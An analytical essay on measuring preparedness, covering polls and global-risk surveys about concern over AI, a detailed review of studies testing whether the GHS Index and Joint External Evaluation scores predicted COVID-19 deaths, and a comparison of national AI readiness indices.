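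A hypothetical preparedness survey might rank AI 20th of the 33 risks, where first is the risk institutions are best prepared for. AI ranks 30th in importance on the two-year view, ten places below its preparedness rank, which would suggest that it gets more attention than it needs. On the ten-year view it ranks 5th, 15 places above its preparedness rank, and would look badly neglected. The right horizon depends on how long the preparations take. A government can write an emergency contact list in a week, but it may need years to hire and train inspectors who understand AI, so the ten-year rating is more relevant to hiring and training inspectors.

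AI's low two-year rank comes partly from how the survey categorizes risks. The World Economic Forum reports that misinformation ranked second over two years and cyber insecurity sixth. AI contributes to both, so respondents who expected it to cause trouble soon could have recorded that concern under those categories, much as in the UN survey.

Ranks also don't show how much severity scores changed. According to the World Economic Forum, biodiversity loss had the sharpest rise in score between the two horizons, although AI climbed more places in the ranking.

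The World Economic Forum's separate survey of business executives asked about risks to their own countries over two years. AI ranked among the top five risks in 20 of 116 countries and first in three, so business leaders in some countries are already very worried about it despite its global rank of 30th.

### The wording of the question

Most of the recent polling on AI comes from the United States. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five random-sample surveys and left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, because their results can be badly wrong. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

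The size of the majority depended on the answers each poll offered. The Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 34 percent chose good. Roser's overall finding holds despite this difference, because the negative side would have led by 52 to 46 percent even if everyone in Pew's middle group had chosen the positive answer.

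Questions about extinction are much more sensitive to wording. Pollsters can ask directly whether people are concerned about it, as in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), or let people name threats themselves. In Britain, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) used an open question, asking 1,452 adults to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. It argues that open questions pick up what is already on respondents' minds and prevent them from choosing a risk they had never heard of. It cites earlier American and Dutch results from the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group. Researchers at University College London put an open question to AI researchers, as reported in Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

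| Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| US adults, 2026 | Which concerns you more, people using AI to do harm or autonomous AI agents doing harm? | 52% people, 33% agents |
| US and Dutch adults, earlier | Name three possible causes of human extinction | About 7% (US) and 11% (Dutch) named AI |
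| Over 4,000 AI researchers | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% existential risk |

Roser adds up the first row to conclude that 73 percent of Americans believe AI might threaten humanity's survival. That reading is reasonable, but it is easy to agree that something "could potentially" happen, and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sensibly be "somewhat concerned". Conversely, people who don't mention AI when asked for three causes of extinction may just consider war, climate change and disease more likely. The share of Americans naming AI later reached 24 percent, according to *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. A commenter there noted that two people can both put AI in their top three and still disagree enormously about how likely extinction is.

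The 3 percent of AI researchers who named extinction as their biggest worry also need not contradict the median of 5 percent in the AI Impacts survey. A researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation, because it is happening now. A question that allows only one answer doesn't record concern about the other risks.

In 2023 YouGov, a polling company, tried to make its own extinction question less leading. It first asked people how likely AI and eight other possible causes were to end humanity. It then asked about concern only if they had not said that AI ending humanity was impossible. This avoids presenting AI as the only danger or assuming that it is one. Asking about likelihood separately also makes the answers about concern easier to interpret.

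The Delphi results also changed when panellists had to choose between risks. Each of the 272 panellists picked up to three of the 24 risks as the most concerning. If everyone had chosen three at random, about 12.5 percent of panellists would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that panellists were influenced by prominent risks outside their own fields, or cared about things that the severity scale missed.

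Measured concern and the difference between political parties also vary with the aspect of AI in question, so whether concern appears bipartisan depends on what a poll asks. Pew found Democrats only 7 points more likely than Republicans to be more concerned than excited (56 to 49 percent). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults held that view, with a 22-point difference between the parties (76 to 54 percent). *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports a 24-point difference on whether AI risks were very serious (53 to 29 percent).

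This concern does not necessarily turn into pressure to prepare. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people, while jobs and children had the most. American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries that Gallup polled.

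Some polls also touch on preparedness by asking about trust. Labow reports that 39 percent of Americans trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, and a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Delphi panel assigned the most responsibility to governments and developers. But people can distrust a group's motives as well as its competence, and these polls do not distinguish between the two.

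### How stable concern is over time

American opinion hardly changed between March and September 2026. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good went from 55 percent to 53 percent.

Roser calculates that Americans concerned about AI outnumbered those excited about it by about two to one in Pew's 2021 survey and by more than five to one in 2026. Pew changed its wording between the two surveys. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, which sounds fairly harmless. Dropping that description may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it, because the AI that people have in mind has also changed a lot.

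Average concern can also stay stable while groups within the population change their views. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If this continues, changes in measured concern may increasingly reflect party politics rather than changes in the technology.

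Rankings of global risks are less steady, because a risk can move when others rise or fall, even if opinion about it stays the same. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) reports that economic downturn and inflation each rose eight places in a single year in its two-year ranking, pushing other risks down.

The Delphi study offers little evidence on whether panellists' views are stable. Its rounds were a month apart, and panellists who left their pre-filled answers unchanged would look consistent even if they had not reconsidered them. Saeri and colleagues propose repeating the exercise as AI develops. To show a trend, the researchers would have to keep the same definition of catastrophe and recruit a similar panel, and even then each repeat would cover a later five-year window.

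## Pandemic preparedness scores tested against COVID-19

The first GHS Index came out in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 began to spread, so researchers could compare almost every country's preparedness score with how it fared in the pandemic. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, and both fared badly. Studies from 2020 found that countries with higher scores reported somewhat more deaths per head. Some later studies that adjusted for older populations and uncounted deaths found the opposite. Their result depends heavily on which estimates of the death toll they used, and it is unclear whether the scores predicted much beyond what national income would have predicted.

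### How the two scores are made

Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, developed the GHS Index with a consulting firm, Economist Impact. The firm's analysts use public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, according to Rose, Paterra and colleagues in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*. The answers produce scores for 34 indicators in six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, health system, compliance with international norms, and risk environment. The last category covers political, social and environmental conditions that could make an outbreak worse, such as ineffective government.

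The overall score is a weighted average of the categories and runs from 0 to 100. In 2019 the United States scored 83.5, the United Kingdom 77.9 and Equatorial Guinea, one of the least prepared countries, 16.2 (Goldschmidt, 2022, *The Global Health Security Index*). The average score was 40.2.

These scores mostly describe capacity, and a country that publishes little may lose marks for things it has.

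In a Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a government and outside experts together assess 19 technical areas. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* that its purpose is to give each country a baseline for measuring its own progress. The JEE doesn't rank countries, but the website Prevent Epidemics averages each country's scores across the 19 areas into a "ReadyScore" from 0 to 100. Among the 96 countries with a ReadyScore, Canada ranked first with 93, and the average was 54. Because the reviews are voluntary, any test of the JEE leaves out about half the world's countries, which may differ from those with scores.

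### The early tests

Haider and colleagues compared countries' GHS Index and JEE scores with their reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The two scores were closely correlated with each other (r = 0.82). Higher scores went with more deaths rather than fewer, though the correlations were weak, at 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE. Very roughly, a correlation of 0.31 means that in about 60 percent of random pairs of countries, the one with the higher score would have had more deaths.

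The GHS Index and the JEE both give credit for laboratories, plans and trained staff, and the GHS Index includes an indicator for having completed a JEE. Their scores could therefore agree closely even if what they measure has little to do with deaths, so the agreement is not evidence that either one is valid.

The researchers also tested whether high-scoring countries found their first case sooner. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported a case imported from China. Countries in the top band of the GHS Index took a median of 26 days from the end of December to do so, those in the middle band 30 days, and the two in the bottom band 27. The timing was far more closely related to air travel. The estimated risk of importing the virus from four Chinese cities explained most of the variation when Nepal was excluded as an outlier.

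The comparison of detection times is a weak test of detection, because the 26 countries don't include any that had cases and missed them. Iran reported 43 cases on 24 February, but a study that Haider and colleagues cite estimated the true number at that time to be about 18,300. A detection score ought to predict this sort of failure, and the comparison excluded it.

When Haider and colleagues added the population's age to their model of deaths, the association with both scores disappeared. Each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 percent more deaths per million. High-scoring countries tend to be rich, and rich countries tend to have older populations, so age explained much of the link between higher scores and more deaths. Even after this adjustment, higher scores were not associated with fewer deaths.

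Countries with higher GHS Index scores still tended to report higher death rates in the autumn. In *Explaining covid-19 performance*, Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.35 between the two on 19 October 2020. Goldschmidt lists six analyses from that year, all of which linked higher scores to worse outcomes, and argues that the researchers drew their conclusions too soon.

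He has a good case. He compared 20 European countries with fairly similar age structures and reasonably reliable data, and repeated the comparison as the pandemic went on.

| Date | Correlation between GHS Index and reported COVID-19 death rate |
|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| Mid-2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia account for much of the change. In July 2020 they had four of the five lowest death rates in the group, and a year later they were among the five highest. The virus had reached western Europe first, so a researcher who stopped counting in mid-2020 would have credited the eastern countries with preventing deaths that had mostly just been delayed. A sample of twenty countries is too small to generalize to the world, but it shows that the result of the test can reverse depending on when deaths are counted.

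### The Lancet study of 177 countries

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), published in the medical journal The Lancet, reported a much larger test. The test covered 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021 and used estimates of all infections and deaths, including those that governments had not recorded. The estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington.

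Deaths per head depend on how many people catch the virus and on how many of those infected die, which is the infection-fatality ratio. Bollyky and colleagues studied the two separately, because masks and border closures mainly affect the first and hospitals the second. They worked in three stages:

1. They estimated what each country's infection rate and fatality ratio would have been under average conditions. For infections, the conditions included season, altitude, population density and income. For fatality, they included age, body mass, smoking, air pollution and income.
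2. They compared these adjusted figures with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 28 tests would be expected to produce one or two false positives by chance, so they required a p-value below 0.0018 (0.05 ÷ 28).
3. They examined how trust and corruption, which had passed the second stage, might have affected infections, by looking at how much people reduced their movements and how many were vaccinated.

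Neither the GHS Index nor the JEE, nor their components, had a meaningful association with infections or fatality. People's trust in one another explained 16.5 percent of the variation in infection rates between countries, and trust in government explained 7.4 percent. Countries with less corruption also had fewer infections. In the third stage, trust and low corruption were associated with higher vaccine coverage in the richer countries where vaccines were widely available.

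Bollyky and colleagues calculate that the world might have had 40.3 percent fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people. The same calculation for trust in government gives 12.9 percent. Both calculations assume that trust caused the difference, which a comparison between countries cannot establish. Trust between people is low where inequality and corruption are high, and either of those could affect infections in other ways, for example by leaving people unable to afford to stay at home. Trust had no association with the fatality ratio, so this evidence does not suggest that it helps infected people survive.

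The finding that preparedness had no association is less conclusive than it looks. Some infection estimates are very uncertain, which makes real associations harder to detect. Afghanistan's estimate, for example, is 988 infections per 1,000 people, with an interval from 507 to 1,111. Splitting deaths into two outcomes and applying a strict threshold to each could also hide a modest effect spread across both.

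The first stage removed the influence of income from infections and fatality but not from the preparedness scores. This shrinks the estimated association if scores and income are correlated. Baum and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.44 between the index and income per head, which would shrink the association by about a fifth (0.44² = 0.19). The other adjustments may shrink it further, but they could hide a strong effect only if they overlapped heavily with the scores. The same problem applies to trust, which still passed the test.

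### Adjusting for age

The main reply to these studies came from Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal conditions, which doesn't depend on whether a doctor diagnosed COVID-19. They then allowed for age with a comparative mortality ratio:

**Comparative mortality ratio = the country's excess deaths ÷ the deaths it would have had at the reference country's death rates**

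To find the second number, they multiplied the US COVID-19 death rate for each age group by the number of people of that age in the country being studied, then added up the results. A ratio above 1 means the country did worse than the United States would have done with the same age structure.

Two invented countries, each with 10 million people, illustrate what the adjustment does. In the reference country, the disease killed 1 in every 1,000 people under 65 and 16 in every 1,000 aged 65 or over.

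| | Young country | Old country |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 9.5 million | 8 million |
| People aged 65 or over | 0.5 million | 2 million |
| Expected deaths under 65 | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Expected deaths at 65 or over | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| Total expected deaths | 17,500 | 40,000 |
| Actual excess deaths | 21,000 | 30,000 |
| Excess deaths per 1,000 people | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 1.20 | 0.75 |

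The old country lost over 40 percent more people, but fewer than its age structure would suggest, while the young country lost more than its age structure would suggest. If the old country also has the higher preparedness score, the crude death rates are evidence against the index, but the ratios support it.

The same thing happened in the real data for 183 countries. The correlation between the GHS Index and excess mortality was 0.11 before the adjustment, indistinguishable from zero, and −0.39 after it. By the same rough conversion, the higher-scoring country in a random pair would have had the lower ratio about 63 percent of the time. After allowing for income, Ledesma and colleagues found that each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

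The ratios were almost the same when any of the other 21 countries with suitable data was used as the reference. However, all of those countries are in Europe, North America or north-east Asia. Ledesma and colleagues cite evidence that the risk of death rises less steeply with age in poorer countries. If so, American rates would give too few expected deaths for a young, poor country, making its ratio too high and its performance look worse than it was. Because such countries usually have low preparedness scores, this could exaggerate the benefit of preparedness.

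The researchers ran 57 tests, so they used a stricter significance cut-off of 0.0009. After they adjusted for income, the p-value for the overall index was 0.0015, which narrowly misses the cut-off. Yet the confidence interval, which is supposed to include the same correction, excludes zero. Of the six categories, only risk environment clearly met the cut-off.

The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, which the publishers compiled during the pandemic, so it was not strictly a test of a prediction. The scores could reflect what countries had built or learned since the outbreak began. However, the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

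Several of the researchers had a stake in the result. Three worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the senior author had helped to create the index. These ties are a reason to look closely at the choices that affected the outcome, especially the choice of death estimates, but not to dismiss the calculations, which are published in detail and include results that count against the researchers.

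### Whose death estimates?

Ledesma and colleagues used excess death estimates from IHME. When they substituted estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist, the GHS Index was no longer reliably associated with excess deaths. After adjusting for income, the coefficients were 0.07 and 0.01, compared with −0.21 using the IHME estimates. Only the risk environment category was still associated with lower mortality.

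The estimates differ most for the countries with the lowest scores. For those scoring under 40, IHME's figures are generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. If IHME is right, poorly prepared countries had very high death tolls and recorded few of the deaths, whereas the WHO's figures would mean they did about as well as other countries after adjusting for age and income.

Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and The Economist relied too much on officially reported deaths. Studies that tested bodies in Africa support this suspicion, including one in Zambia that put actual COVID-19 deaths at ten times the reported number. But most countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia lack the data for a direct count, so all three groups filled the gaps with statistical models. If a model uses income or the quality of health care to estimate missing deaths, its estimates will vary with those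 variables whether or not the real deaths did. Part of the correlation between estimated deaths and a preparedness score would then come from the model.

The group's next paper, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024), measured under-reporting by dividing reported deaths by IHME's estimate of all COVID-19 deaths. By the end of 2021, high-income countries had reported 74.6 percent of their estimated deaths, and sub-Saharan Africa had reported 8.8 percent. If two countries each lost 1,000 people per million and reported deaths at these rates, one would report 746 deaths per million and the other 88. A ranking by reported deaths would place the second country well ahead, even though both had the same death rate.

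After allowing for income, the researchers found that a GHS Index score 10 percent higher went with a 10.6 percent higher share of deaths reported. They then recalculated the link between scores and deaths in three steps, for the first 300 days after each country's first reported death:

| Death rate used | Change in death rate when the score is 10 percent higher |
|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 9% higher |
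| All estimated deaths | 1% lower |
| All estimated deaths, adjusted for age | 10% lower |

After correcting for uncounted deaths, higher preparedness scores were no longer associated with higher death rates. After a further correction for age, higher scores were associated with lower death rates, though the uncertainty interval for that estimate barely includes no effect. Results for the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) were similar, with higher scores associated with a 15 percent lower death rate after both corrections.

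This paper has the same weakness as the 2023 paper, because its measure of complete reporting also depends on IHME's totals. When the researchers instead compared reported deaths with excess-death estimates from the WHO or The Economist, the overall index was no longer reliably associated with complete reporting.

Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, reached a compatible conclusion with a different method. They studied 85 countries and measured the severity of the disease in the first wave by comparing patients' death rate with their recovery rate. In simple correlations, high scores again went with worse outcomes. In models that included many factors together, age carried most of the weight and how early the outbreak began carried some. Higher scores in the index's detection category were still associated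 with worse outcomes, but the effect was now very small. High-scoring countries also had fewer excess deaths that officials had not attributed to COVID-19, as one would expect if those countries identified more of the deaths it caused.

These studies make it very unlikely that preparedness increased deaths. They are less convincing evidence that it reduced deaths, because that conclusion still depends on disputed estimates for the countries with the lowest scores.

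### Whether the scores add anything to income

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided most of the modelling. They included only the 59 countries with GHS Index scores and complete monthly death registers from 2015 to 2024. For each country, they estimated expected deaths by projecting the 2015 to 2019 trend in deaths forwards. They then calculated excess deaths as a fraction of expected deaths, so 0.10 means 10 percent more deaths than expected.

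Dividing by expected deaths also partly adjusts for age, since a country with an older population has more expected deaths in any year. Goldschmidt cites British evidence that COVID-19 raised the existing risk of death by about the same proportion in most population groups. If that holds elsewhere, the measure is roughly fair to countries with older and younger populations.

Higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association was very weak from 2022 to 2024. The early association is the best evidence that the scores contain some information about outcomes, because it doesn't depend on estimates of unregistered deaths. But when Jang and colleagues divided the countries into advanced and emerging economies, the early association was mostly no longer statistically significant. Advanced economies had higher scores (57.9 on average, against 47.4) and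 fewer excess deaths. That difference can produce a negative association across all 59 countries even if scores and excess deaths are unrelated within each group.

Dividing the sample also makes associations harder to find. In a group of 30 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so a real correlation of 0.3 would usually be missed. Ledesma and colleagues also divided countries by income in the 2024 paper. In all four of their groups, each 10 percent increase in the score was associated with a 9 to 22 percent lower death rate. Every interval narrowly included no effect, but the agreement between the groups suggests that the index may measure something besides wealth. The evidence would be stronger if it did not come from IHME's figures.

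In Goldschmidt's 20 European countries, the index had a correlation of −0.69 with excess mortality by July 2021, and income per head had a correlation of −0.71. A forecast of excess mortality in these countries based on income alone would therefore have been about as accurate as one based on the index's 140 questions.

Holding income constant can remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure, because rich countries can afford laboratories, trained staff and reserves of equipment, and these may be how money saves lives. Whether to adjust for income therefore depends on how the results will be used. Adjusting could mislead a government that is deciding whether to build laboratories, because it could hide some of the benefit of laboratories that only rich countries have. It is more appropriate when the index is used to predict outcomes, because it helps show whether the index improves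 on figures that are already available. The index seems to add little to them.

Jang and colleagues warn that their sample over-represents richer countries, so their study does not establish what happened in the poorest ones, where IHME and the WHO disagree most.

### Which parts of the index tracked deaths

In their 2023 paper, Ledesma and colleagues reported how each category and indicator correlated with the comparative mortality ratio. A negative correlation means that countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality for their age structure.

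| Part of the index | Correlation |
|---|---|
| **Risk environment (whole category)** | **−0.59** |
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| Capacity of hospitals and clinics | −0.41 |
| Access to communications infrastructure | −0.40 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Rehearsing response plans | −0.12 |
| Epidemiology workforce | −0.11 |
| Financing | −0.06 |
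| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |
| Completing international evaluations such as the JEE | +0.17 |

The strongest correlations are mostly with factors that no health ministry controls, such as effective government and public confidence, which help a country with almost any problem. Correlations are close to zero for items that most people would recognise as emergency preparation, such as rehearsals, emergency operations and dedicated money. These figures come before any adjustment for income, so the strongest correlations are probably inflated, since rich countries tend to have effective governments.

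The data are consistent with rehearsals having a useful effect or none. With about 180 countries, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is roughly 0.15 either way, so the true correlation for rehearsals could be anywhere from slightly above zero to about −0.27. After adjustment for income, five extra points for rehearsals had the same estimated benefit as five extra points for the whole prevention category, a reduction of 0.11 in the ratio, but the interval was much wider, from a reduction of 0.29 to an increase of 0.06.

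The indicator was also crude. In the 2019 edition, according to Rose and colleagues, countries could score only 0, 50 or 100 for rehearsing their plans, and 72.9 percent scored zero. Such a score can't distinguish a demanding exercise that led to changes from a meeting that changed nothing. The two top-ranked countries had both rehearsed for pandemic influenza, the United Kingdom in Exercise Cygnus and the United States in Crimson Contagion, but the fact that they held these exercises doesn't show how well they used the lessons.

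Rose and colleagues, who included people from all three organisations behind the index, had tested the 2019 edition against The Economist's estimates of excess deaths. In their model, countries that scored higher for rehearsals had slightly more deaths, and so did those with lower political and security risk. They attributed the first result to coarse scoring and the second to better death registration in well-governed countries. The second explanation is plausible, since countries with excess-death estimates scored 57.9 on average for surveillance and reporting, while those without scored 22.5. But in the 2023 paper, low political and security risk was associated with much lower mortality. The direction of the association therefore depends on the death estimates and the other variables in the model, which makes the indicator a poor basis for advice.

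Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tested each category separately, so their figures also cannot show whether the other categories mattered after adjusting for risk environment. Stoto and colleagues describe the analysis as if it had made this adjustment. Jang and colleagues put all six categories into one model for 2021, and only early detection and risk environment were significantly associated with excess mortality. Health-system capacity mattered less than they had expected, but they caution that the categories overlap too much for the model to separate their effects cleanly.

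Risk environment is therefore the category with the most support, though Bollyky and colleagues found no association for it either. Early detection is the only category of practical preparation that stands out in Jang's model, and that result comes from a single year of data on 59 mostly richer countries.

### Politics, trust and unused capacity

Baum and colleagues proposed ten reasons why the index failed to predict national performance. Some involve a country's circumstances, such as its geography, its links to the rest of the world and whether its government is centralised. Others involve its society, including inequality, social security and the strength of civil society. They also criticised the index for relying on experts who shared rich countries' priorities, giving too much credit to national wealth, and assessing health systems poorly. The remaining two reasons are political leadership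 and the gap between having a capacity and using it.

Their best example of unused capacity is the United States, which scored well for training epidemiologists, but where political interference kept the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using their expertise in the response. In England, the government gave testing and contact tracing to private companies without relevant experience, bypassing local public health staff who had it. A score for trained staff could have been accurate in both countries without reflecting these decisions.

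The United States ranked first on the index but had only the 41st lowest mortality ratio among the 57 high-income countries in the 2023 analysis. It ranked 30th for risk environment. Ledesma and colleagues attribute its poor result partly to differing state policies, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public.

However, Baum and colleagues offer many explanations, ten in all, for one weak correlation, and they chose them after seeing which countries had done well. Much of that correlation came from age, timing and uncounted deaths. Later events also undercut some of their examples. Vietnam ranked 50th on the index and had reported no deaths by July 2020, so both Haider and Baum cited it as a success. By September 2021, as Goldschmidt notes, it had more than 13,000 new cases a day and one of the strictest lockdowns in the world. Vietnam's early measures may still have saved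 many lives by delaying the worst of the outbreak until vaccines existed, but a ranking based on 2020 would have been premature.

The evidence for trust is stronger because it comes from many countries, but the results depend on how researchers measure trust. Bollyky and colleagues found associations with trust in other people and in government, but none with trust in science. In the 2023 analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, confidence in government was associated with lower mortality, but trust in the government's medical advice was not after adjusting for income. Rose and colleagues found fewer excess deaths in countries where people perceived less corruption. At 500 days, each additional point on a 100-point scale of clean government was associated with 3.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 people.

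Even if trust does save lives, it isn't obvious that it belongs in a preparedness score. Adding it might improve the predictions, but a health ministry could then score lower because of a corruption scandal in another department. Stoto and colleagues argue that countries can press one another to build laboratories but cannot hold one another to account for having good leaders or trusting citizens. Bollyky and colleagues are more hopeful, pointing to Liberia and Sierra Leone, where health workers rebuilt trust during the Ebola epidemic with the help of survivors, religious leaders and local liaison teams. Such work can be planned, staffed and practised, which makes it a better candidate for an index than the level of trust itself.

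### Whether the scores were supposed to predict

The makers of the index and several of its critics agree that the scores were not designed to forecast deaths. Rose and colleagues compare them with a fire-safety inspection. An inspector can record whether a building has working alarms and practises evacuations, but cannot know whether people will leave when the alarm sounds, and the alarm is worth having even if they don't.

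The comparison is sound for a single building. But across thousands of buildings, an insurer would expect those with good inspection results to have fewer deaths, and would investigate if they didn't. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the global response to COVID-19, took a similar view. Stoto and colleagues quote its call for "a fundamental reassessment" that would test how institutions operate under stress, including where coordination and decisions break down.

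Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic seem to have done well despite low preparedness scores. Bollyky and colleagues report that all three had low adjusted rates of infection and fatality, and conclude that a high ranking was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Stoto and colleagues maintain that the capacities in the scores are necessary for a good outcome, but if so, no badly prepared country should have done well.

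That conclusion is premature, because a country with a low total score may still have had the capacities that mattered, and estimates for a country such as Burundi rest on very little data. A capacity can also be necessary only at certain stages. For example, a laboratory that is essential for identifying a new virus may be of little use once the virus is everywhere.

Stoto and colleagues have stronger objections to the tests. A count of deaths at one date ignores differences between social groups and the economic and social damage of the response. It also combines several phases of the pandemic, with different variants and policies, into one number. A capacity that helped greatly for three months might not show up in a two-year total. Rose and colleagues found some signs of this. Countries with previous experience of the coronavirus diseases SARS or MERS tended to have fewer excess deaths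 in the first 300 days, but the advantage had faded by day 500, perhaps because other countries had caught up.

In their 2023 paper, Ledesma and colleagues state that the index was never meant as a predictive model, but also that their results confirm that preparing for pandemics reduces mortality. If a correlation with deaths can count as evidence for the index, then the lack of one can count as evidence against it, even if the index wasn't designed to make predictions.

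How people use a score matters as well as what its makers intended. Readers of a league table may assume that the top country is the safest. Haider and colleagues argue that the index encouraged the WHO's early belief that poor countries were in the most danger, which they call a damaging mistake. Their data stopped in July 2020, and if IHME's later estimates are right, the WHO was not so wrong. Still, an organisation deciding where to send help in January 2020 had to make a forecast, and the index was one of the few sources it could consult.

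### What "failed to predict" can fairly mean

The 2019 ranking did not identify the countries that would do best, and any ministry that took reassurance from a position near the top was misled. The United States ranked first, and adjusting for age does not justify that position. It can be compared with Australia and New Zealand, which were among the four countries with the lowest mortality ratios, without settling the dispute over African death estimates.

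In countries with good death registers, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths during the first two years of the pandemic, which means the scores contained some information. The 2020 correlations between higher scores and worse outcomes have ordinary explanations, so it is not fair to conclude that preparation made outcomes worse. A more defensible criticism is that the index has not been shown to predict much among countries of similar wealth, where a forecast would have been most useful.

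These tests also do not show that particular capacities are worthless. COVID-19 was one disease with one pattern of risk, and it struck neighbouring countries in shared waves, so the 177 countries are not 177 independent observations. Bollyky and colleagues point out that laboratories, for example, might matter more against another disease.

The index's 2019 report concluded that no country was fully prepared, and Baum and colleagues give it credit for this. The warning was true and may have been valuable, but it doesn't validate the index's scores. The report did not define a score that would have been enough, and almost any serious pandemic would have seemed to prove it correct.

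The results also depend on decisions that researchers made after the pandemic had begun. Changing the date moved the correlation in Europe from +0.52 to −0.71. Changing the source of the death estimates removed the association in the 2023 study, and dividing countries by wealth weakened the one in the 2026 study. Each choice can be justified, so anyone with a prior opinion of the index can easily find results that confirm it. The publishers of a score could make this harder by stating in advance which outcome they expect it to track, over what period, after which adjustments and according to whose data.

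## Country scores for AI readiness

Most country scores for AI readiness measure how well a country could use AI, which has little to do with whether it could cope with harm from AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which focuses on harm, found that about two thirds of the 24 countries it assessed had well-developed arrangements for setting AI standards and for monitoring risks. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents, and about a fifth for controlling the deployment of AI systems. The difference is partly due to the rating rules. A country could earn a high rating for standards with documents alone, but it needed a record of action to earn one for incident reporting or deployment controls.

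### What the best-known indices measure

The AI Preparedness Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) covers 174 countries. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, describes its four components: digital infrastructure; skills and labour-market policies; innovation and links with other economies; and regulation and ethics. In 2023 the United States scored 0.77 out of 1, France 0.70 and China 0.64. Two parts of the index relate to risk, since labour-market policies affect how workers fare if AI takes over their jobs, and regulation may prevent some harms. But a country could score well on all four components without anyone in its government knowing how to respond to an AI-assisted attack on hospitals.

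The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. Earlier editions measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) replaced this with a broader question: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They scored 195 countries on 69 indicators, which they grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars:

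- **Policy capacity:** a national AI policy with resources behind it
- **Governance:** principles and practices that protect people's rights
- **AI infrastructure:** computing power and good data
- **Public sector adoption:** testing AI in government and expanding what works
- **Development and diffusion:** a mature AI industry and a skilled workforce
- **Resilience:** managing the social, economic and environmental effects of AI, and preparing for new risks to national security

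Of the six pillars, resilience is the closest to preparedness for AI risks, and governance overlaps with it. If the pillars counted equally, resilience would make up a sixth of the total score, and national security is only one part of resilience. A government could therefore rise far in the ranking by buying computing power and using AI in its tax office.

Other indices have a similar emphasis. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) lists the main dimensions of six of them, including Stanford University's and the British publisher Tortoise Media's. These dimensions include infrastructure, investment, innovation and regulation, but not incident reporting or emergency response. Rost's own index is much narrower, scoring 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they would be if AI systems turned out to have feelings. The United Kingdom scores highest, with 49 out of 100.

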